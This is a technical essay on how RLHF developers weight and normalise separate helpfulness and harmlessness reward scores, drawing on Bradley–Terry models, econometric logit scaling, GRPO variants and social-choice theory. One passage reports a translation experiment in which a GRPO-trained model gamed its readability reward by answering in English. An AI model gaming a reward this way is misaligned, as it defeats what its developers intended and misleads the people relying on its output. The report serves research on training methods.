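| Test | Comparisons only | Amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the model a labeller prefers | 83.3% | 90.3% |
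| Favours the better response in new pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighting pairs by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, for differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard, a test against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The test in the first row is the most informative. The two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could judge each model as a whole. The methods disagreed in 48 of 401 cases. In those cases, the version with amounts picked a model at least as good as the other model 92 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for the standard version. This is good evidence that the amounts help when an improvement on one prompt has to be weighed against improvements on others. But the labellers considered all three responses from each model together, so the test involved no gamble.

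Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker. Training on amounts reduced the squared error in predicting new amounts by 56 percent, but one would expect that from a model trained to predict amounts. The paper also objects that the amounts do not follow the logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry model, but that curve describes the noise when annotators compare one pair of responses, and the model does not restrict how gaps vary from pair to pair. Several people labelled a small set of the pairs, and they agreed only about 67 percent of the time.

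Asking people how much they would pay for a response also does not replace the lottery test. The paper proves that training on enough of these amounts finds the best model, but it assumes that every extra dollar adds the same utility. Suppose Jo would pay $2 to get A instead of C, and $1.20 to get B instead of C. These amounts match the helpfulness scores. But if Jo would rather have $1.20 for certain than a 60 percent chance of $2, she may well prefer B for certain to a 60 percent chance of A and a 40 percent chance of C. Her vNM utility would then not be a linear function of the amounts she would pay.

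*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* lists ratings based on lottery choices as future work. No published experiment seems to have asked annotators to choose between lotteries over language-model responses. Such choices could show which function of each score to add, if a developer's preferences also pass the coin-flip test for additive independence. If judges were indifferent at 60 percent for helpfulness and 45 percent for harmlessness, and at the matching points on many other prompts, the developer would have good evidence for using the scores as they are. If they were indifferent at 76 and 62 percent, she should flatten the scores first. But a judge who considers only helpfulness cannot tell her how much harmlessness to give up for more helpfulness.

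## What do the weights mean when each score has its own unit?

The weights in a sum of reward-model scores are exchange rates between units, so equal weights do not mean the objectives are equally important. The unit of each score depends on how random its annotators' choices are. Greaves separated the problem of units from the problem of curvature. The problem of units would remain even if every score had the right curvature.

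### When annotators become noisier

In the locked-door example, response B (the general explanation) narrowly beats A (the lock-picking instructions) and C (the refusal) when both weights are 1. If the developer replaces her harmlessness annotators with people who value the responses identically but whose choices are twice as noisy, the harmlessness scores halve. The table also shows the result of replacing the helpfulness annotators instead.

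| Annotators with doubled noise | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | B |
| Harmlessness annotators | 2.0 | 1.65 | 1.0 | A |
| Helpfulness annotators | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | C |

If the harmlessness annotators were careless, the model would therefore explain how to pick locks, even though nobody thinks the instructions are any safer than before. The developer could correct for this by doubling the weight on harmlessness, but she could not tell from the comparisons alone that she should, because they do not separate the annotators' noise from the size of the differences in harmlessness.

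Econometricians have the same problem when they study how people choose between, say, a bus and a train. Their logit models use the same formula as the Bradley–Terry model, with a coefficient for each attribute, such as price or travel time. *Nested logit* (2026) explains that each coefficient is multiplied by the model's scale, which is larger when choices are less noisy, and that only the product affects the choice probabilities. Doubling the scale and halving every coefficient therefore changes no probability. For this reason, *logitr* (2022), which describes software for fitting these models, warns against directly comparing coefficients from different data sets. In 1993, the marketing researchers Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a way to test whether two sets of choices differ only in scale.

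A common solution is to express everything in money. Suppose that in one city, each extra minute of travel lowers the log-odds of choosing the train by 0.1, and each extra dollar lowers them by 0.5. A minute is then worth 20 cents. In a second city where choices are twice as noisy, both numbers halve, to 0.05 and 0.25, so their ratio is unchanged and a minute is still worth 20 cents. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) notes that one can build this conversion into the model by fixing the coefficient of one attribute and estimating the scale instead.

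Reward models for separate objectives have no shared attribute for converting their scores to a common unit, because helpfulness annotators compare responses only for helpfulness and harmlessness annotators compare them only for harmlessness.

### Two judges who agree

An equal-weight sum of Bradley–Terry scores measures something definite. Suppose one judge compares A and B for helpfulness, another compares them for harmlessness, and neither knows the other's choice. B's lead of 0.1 over A is the log-odds that both judges chose B, given that they chose the same response.

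1. The helpfulness judge chooses B with probability 0.310, because B's helpfulness score is 0.8 lower. The harmlessness judge chooses B with probability 0.711, because B's harmlessness score is 0.9 higher.
2. Both choose B with probability 0.310 × 0.711 = 0.220. Both choose A with probability 0.690 × 0.289 = 0.199.
3. If we consider only the cases where they agree, the odds in favour of B are 0.220 / 0.199, or about 1.105. This is exp(0.1).

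The same is true of any two responses y and y'. The odds that a judge chooses y are the exponential of the score gap on that judge's objective. Given that the two judges agree, the odds that they chose y are the product of their separate odds:

exp(gap on helpfulness) × exp(gap on harmlessness) = exp(sum of the gaps).

So the difference between the equal-weight totals for y and y' is the log-odds that two independent judges, one for each objective, both choose y, given that they agree.

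A whole-number weight is the number of judges for that score. Weights of 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness mean a panel of two helpfulness judges and one harmlessness judge, counting only the cases where all three agree. B's total is then 0.7 lower than A's, so the panel chooses A in about 67 percent of those cases. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 have the same ratio as a panel of seven helpfulness judges and three harmlessness judges.

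The constant β, which sets the strength of the drift penalty, also affects the number of judges. With β at 1 and equal weights, the best policy multiplies the probability of B relative to A by the odds that one helpfulness judge and one harmlessness judge choose B, given that they agree. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is the odds that ten helpfulness judges and ten harmlessness judges choose B, given that all twenty agree. These odds are about 2.7 to 1, which is why the trained policy in the original example gave B 58 percent of the time and A 21 percent.

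Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, proved a closely related result about annotators who all answer the same question. They used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to choices among more than two options. Averaging the annotators' scores gives the same choice probabilities as taking the geometric mean of their probabilities for each option and rescaling to add up to 1. For two judges, the average is half the sum, so the odds in favour of B over A would be exp(0.05). Park and colleagues also consider rules that lean towards the lowest or highest score, and each corresponds to another way of pooling probabilities, so the correspondence gives no special reason to average.

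It is unclear why a developer should care about the odds given agreement. Judges disagree most when one response is much better on one objective and much worse on the other, which is when the developer most needs to know how to trade the objectives off. Two judges comparing A with C would disagree 79 percent of the time. All twenty judges on a panel would agree about A and B less than once in two million comparisons.

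Other ways of combining the same judgments can produce a different winner. Suppose one response is 1 point ahead on helpfulness and 3 points behind on harmlessness, and a panel has two helpfulness judges and one harmlessness judge. The weighted total is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, so the response loses. But if the panel decides by majority vote, the response wins 55 percent of the time, because the two helpfulness judges can outvote the third. The weighted sum depends only on the cases where all three judges agree, which make up just 9 percent of the total.

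This reading also gives more influence to judges with extreme probabilities. Suppose one judge thinks a response has a 60 percent chance of being the better one, and another thinks it has a 20 percent chance. The geometric mean of their probabilities, after rescaling, is 38 percent. If the first judge reported 90 percent instead, the mean would be 60 percent. Park and colleagues consider annotators who exaggerate and design payments that make honest reports the best strategy. But even an honest annotator may have extreme probabilities because the differences are easy for her to see.

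### Dividing by the spread

Many developers try to put rewards on a common scale by normalising them. They often train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy produces a group of responses to each prompt. In the basic version, the training program adds up each response's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. The result, called the **advantage**, determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of that response.

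This division does not stop one reward from dominating the sum. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved that with very large groups and uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. In one of their simulations, two rewards had standard deviations of 1 and 5, which gives correlations of about 0.20 and 0.98. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model both for agreeing with its other answers to a question and for being confident. When they added the raw rewards, confidence dominated the training signal by roughly a factor of ten.

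MO-GRPO converts each reward to a z-score by subtracting the group's average for that reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, then adds up each response's z-scores. If the rewards are uncorrelated, they all have the same correlation with the advantage. GDPO also adds up z-scores, then normalises the totals across all the prompts in a batch.

Liu and colleagues had a second reason for designing GDPO this way. Suppose a group has two responses, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. GRPO gives the better response the same advantage whether it wins on both rewards or wins on one and ties on the other, because dividing by the standard deviation of the totals removes the difference. GDPO gives it twice the advantage when it wins on both.

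Ichihara and colleagues tested MO-GRPO on translation into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Training a small Llama model with GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to score well on readability by answering in English. With MO-GRPO, both scores rose slightly, to 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. A language model judge preferred the MO-GRPO model to the original 69 percent of the time, and the GRPO model to the original 36 percent of the time.

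A similar experiment with Chinese suggests that much of this benefit came from compensating for a badly designed reward. The GRPO model gave answers that were not in Chinese 69 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for MO-GRPO. When the experimenters added a large penalty for such answers, these rates fell to 1.2 and 0.6 percent, and the two methods did almost equally well with the judge.

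GDPO also did better than GRPO in Liu and colleagues' experiments. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to use software tools averaged 32.8 percent accuracy with GDPO and 30.2 percent with GRPO. The rewards came from fixed checks rather than annotators' comparisons. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used GDPO to combine a Bradley–Terry reward for an image's attractiveness with a checklist reward for following the prompt. Training an image model on either reward alone lowered its score on the other, but training on both with GDPO raised the checklist score by 10.5 percent and the Bradley–Terry score by 3.5 percent.

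Z-scores have the advantage of not depending on the unit or zero point of any reward. If the harmlessness annotators' noise doubles and all their scores halve, the z-scores stay the same. But within a group, a sum of z-scores is a weighted sum of the original scores plus a constant, and the weight on each score is 1 divided by its standard deviation in that group. The weights therefore depend on which responses the policy happened to produce.

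Suppose the policy also produces response F, which insults the user and rambles about doors. F scores −4 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, worse than C on both. Or suppose the policy produces response G, which gives slightly worse instructions than A and suggests waiting until the neighbours are asleep. G scores 1 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness, worse than A on both.

| Group | A | B | C | Added response | Winner |
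|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | −0.05 | 0.08 | −0.03 | – | B |
| A, B, C and F | −0.42 | 0.50 | 1.53 | −1.61 | C |
| A, B, C and G | 1.45 | 0.73 | −0.47 | −1.72 | A |

The scores of A, B and C are the same in every row. Adding F increases the spread of helpfulness scores, so the weight on helpfulness falls to less than a third of the weight on harmlessness, and the refusal ranks first. Adding G increases the spread of harmlessness scores, so the weight on harmlessness falls, and the lock-picking instructions rank first. A single very harmful response therefore reduces the weight that training gives to harmlessness in the rest of its group.

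Small differences can also count too much. If the two responses in a group of two get different scores on a reward, their z-scores are equal and opposite, and the same size however large the difference is. Suppose one response is 0.01 points more helpful and 3 points more harmful than the other. With equal weights, both total zero, so training does not favour the safer one.

Unlike the weights in MO-GRPO, the weights in Harsanyi's theorem stay fixed for every lottery the observer ranks. Mongin's result about dictatorship explains why MO-GRPO, which needs no common unit, cannot have fixed weights. Adding z-scores avoids dictatorship by making the comparison between two responses depend on the other responses in the group.

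Even after normalisation, the weights developers choose may not control what the model prioritises. Liu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of responses over the limit by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when they lowered the weight to 0.25. They attribute this to the difference in difficulty, since the model learns to write short answers much faster than correct ones. When they gave the length reward only to correct answers, changing its weight had more predictable effects.

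### Fixed scales and relative utilitarianism

A developer could avoid the dependence on the group by dividing each score by a fixed number. Ichihara and colleagues estimated the average and spread of each reward on one translation data set and used those estimates throughout training. This worked almost as well as MO-GRPO, and they concluded that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group. But the estimates depend on the prompts used, and the researchers found different averages and spreads on other translation data.

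*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) divides each reward by its standard deviation across the current batch of prompts and sets every weight to 1. One bad response affects the standard deviation of a whole batch less than that of a small group, but the effective weights on the raw scores still change during training as the standard deviations change.

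*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calibrates its helpfulness and harmlessness rewards with fixed statistics from 512 prompts, then divides both by one shared number. At this stage, the sampled responses cannot change the ratio between the two objectives. But ORPG then computes a separate gradient for each objective, which is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that improves that objective fastest. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, ORPG makes their influence more equal. If they conflict, it removes the part of each that works against the other. The balance between the objectives therefore changes at every training step.

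Fang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with several methods and averaged its scores over three sets of test prompts.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.107 | 6.411 |
| GDPO | 5.174 | 6.435 |
| Adding the two gradients | 5.193 | 6.695 |
| ORPG | 5.589 | 6.904 |

GDPO's advantage over GRPO on harmlessness is smaller than the variation between training runs. ORPG did better than the other methods on both objectives, so it ranks first under any positive weights, whatever the units. But the same reward models provided the training rewards and the test scores, so the result may partly reflect those models' errors. If one method had produced the more helpful model and another the more harmless one, we could not have told from the scores which model was better.

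Economists have studied a similar normalisation of people's utilities. In 1999, Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave axioms for **relative utilitarianism**, which adds up vNM utilities scaled from 0 to 1, as Peitler and Schlag's rule does. For the locked-door scores, the rule gives B a total of 1.05 and A and C 1 each. C wins if F becomes an option, and A wins if G does, as with z-scores.

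However, relative utilitarianism uses the same list of options for everyone, and the list does not change between samples. Only the best and worst options set the scale, so repeating an option makes no difference, whereas repeating a response in a group changes the group's standard deviation. A comparable list for a developer would have to include every response the policy could give, so the unit of helpfulness would depend on the score of the worst possible response, even if that response were nonsense.

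Relative utilitarianism also has an ethical rationale that does not carry over to objectives. It gives each person the same maximum influence on the outcome, which is one way to treat people as equals. That is not a reason to give helpfulness and harmlessness equal influence. Harmlessness should probably matter far more than helpfulness on a prompt about making a poison, and it should hardly matter on a prompt about formatting a spreadsheet.

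### Counting just-noticeable differences

Another unit is the **just-noticeable difference**, the smallest change that a person can detect. Edgeworth's idea of counting steps of happiness used such a unit. In 1952, Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz proposed a social ranking that counts how many distinguishable levels separate two options for each person and gives every level the same importance. Yew-Kwang Ng reached a similar sum in 1975. His main premise was roughly that a change is good for society if at least half the people notice an improvement and nobody notices a loss.

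Rossella Argenziano and Itzhak Gilboa have used this approach to defend weighted sums without relying on lotteries. They assume that society's ranking also has a threshold below which differences do not register, and that when a change affects only one person, society ranks it as that person does. If Ann can just notice an improvement in her own situation, and Bob can just notice one in his, then each improvement must be just large enough to count for society. If we repeat this step by step, every just-noticeable improvement adds the same amount to the social total, whoever receives it. The result is a sum of individual utilities, each weighted by 1 divided by that person's just-noticeable difference.

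This argument fits Bradley–Terry scores surprisingly well. The Bradley–Terry model has no sharp threshold, but psychologists often define a just-noticeable difference as one that people detect 75 percent of the time. Under the model, this is a gap of about 1.1 points (the natural logarithm of 3) for every objective. A sum with equal weights therefore gives every just-noticeable difference the same value. B is about 0.7 just-noticeable differences worse than A on helpfulness and 0.8 better on harmlessness.

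The usual objection is that people who can detect finer differences do not have more at stake. A trained wine taster may notice twenty levels of quality where most people notice four, but a good bottle need not benefit her five times as much. The same objection applies to annotators. Suppose the developer gives her harmlessness annotators clearer guidelines, which halves their choice noise. Their scores double, so the totals become 2 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C, and the refusal wins. The scores doubled because the annotators became more reliable, even though burglary is no more harmful than before.

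Disagreement between annotators has a similar effect. Almost everyone agrees about which of two responses has better grammar, so a reward model for grammar would learn large gaps between scores. If a quarter of annotators always disagree with the rest about which response is more harmful, the gap is only 1.1 points, however strongly each side feels. With equal weights, an uncontroversial objective can count for more than a serious one that annotators disagree about.

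Someone who thinks welfare is a feeling could defend using a noticeable step as the unit of a person's welfare. If a person cannot feel the difference between two states, perhaps neither is better for her, and a noticeable step is then the smallest possible change in her welfare. I find this defence hard to reject outright, but it does not apply to annotators, who notice differences between texts, not between their own feelings. A homeowner can suffer greatly from following instructions whose danger an annotator barely noticed.

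### Fitting the weights to overall judgments

A more practical way to get a common unit is to ask people for overall judgments. The developer could show annotators pairs of responses, ask which is better all things considered, and find the weights that best predict their choices:

log-odds of the overall choice = w1 × gap on helpfulness + w2 × gap on harmlessness.

This is a logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome. According to Ban, Hsu and colleagues, the Autorubric-T2I system fits one to people's choices between images to learn how much each of its rules for judging an image should count.

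Suppose overall judges choose B over A 62 percent of the time and C over A 73 percent of the time, so the log-odds are 0.5 and 1. The weights that reproduce these choices are 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness. If the harmlessness annotators become twice as noisy, which halves their scores, the fitted weight on harmlessness rises to 2 and the predictions stay the same. If the overall judges become twice as noisy, both weights halve and their ratio is unchanged. This ratio is how much helpfulness the judges would give up for one more point of harmlessness, like the price of a minute of travel in the commuting example.

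With only three responses, two weights can reproduce any set of Bradley–Terry scores for the overall judges, so the developer would need many more responses to test whether a weighted sum describes the judges well. The judges might, for example, give helpfulness no credit once a response becomes dangerous, and then no fixed weights would fit their scores.

Developers who tune weights by hand do something similar. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* raised the weight on safety, and that choice reflected a view of how the trained model should behave and also corrected for whatever units the rewards had. A developer who retrains one reward model with new annotators should therefore check the weights again, even if her priorities have not changed.

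Weights chosen in this way have a clear meaning, but the sum is now a model of the judges who made the overall comparisons. Their choices justify it, and Harsanyi's theorem is not needed to explain the weights. The developer could instead train a single reward model directly on the overall comparisons. She might still prefer the sum because fitting two weights takes far less data than training a reward model, and she can see from the weights how the judges trade one objective against the other.

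She would also need to decide whose judgments to use. People who chat with a language model may care little about harms to strangers, and weights that accurately predict their choices would reflect that. If she pools judges who disagree about how much harm to accept, the fitted weights depend partly on whose choices are most consistent, so noise again affects the result.
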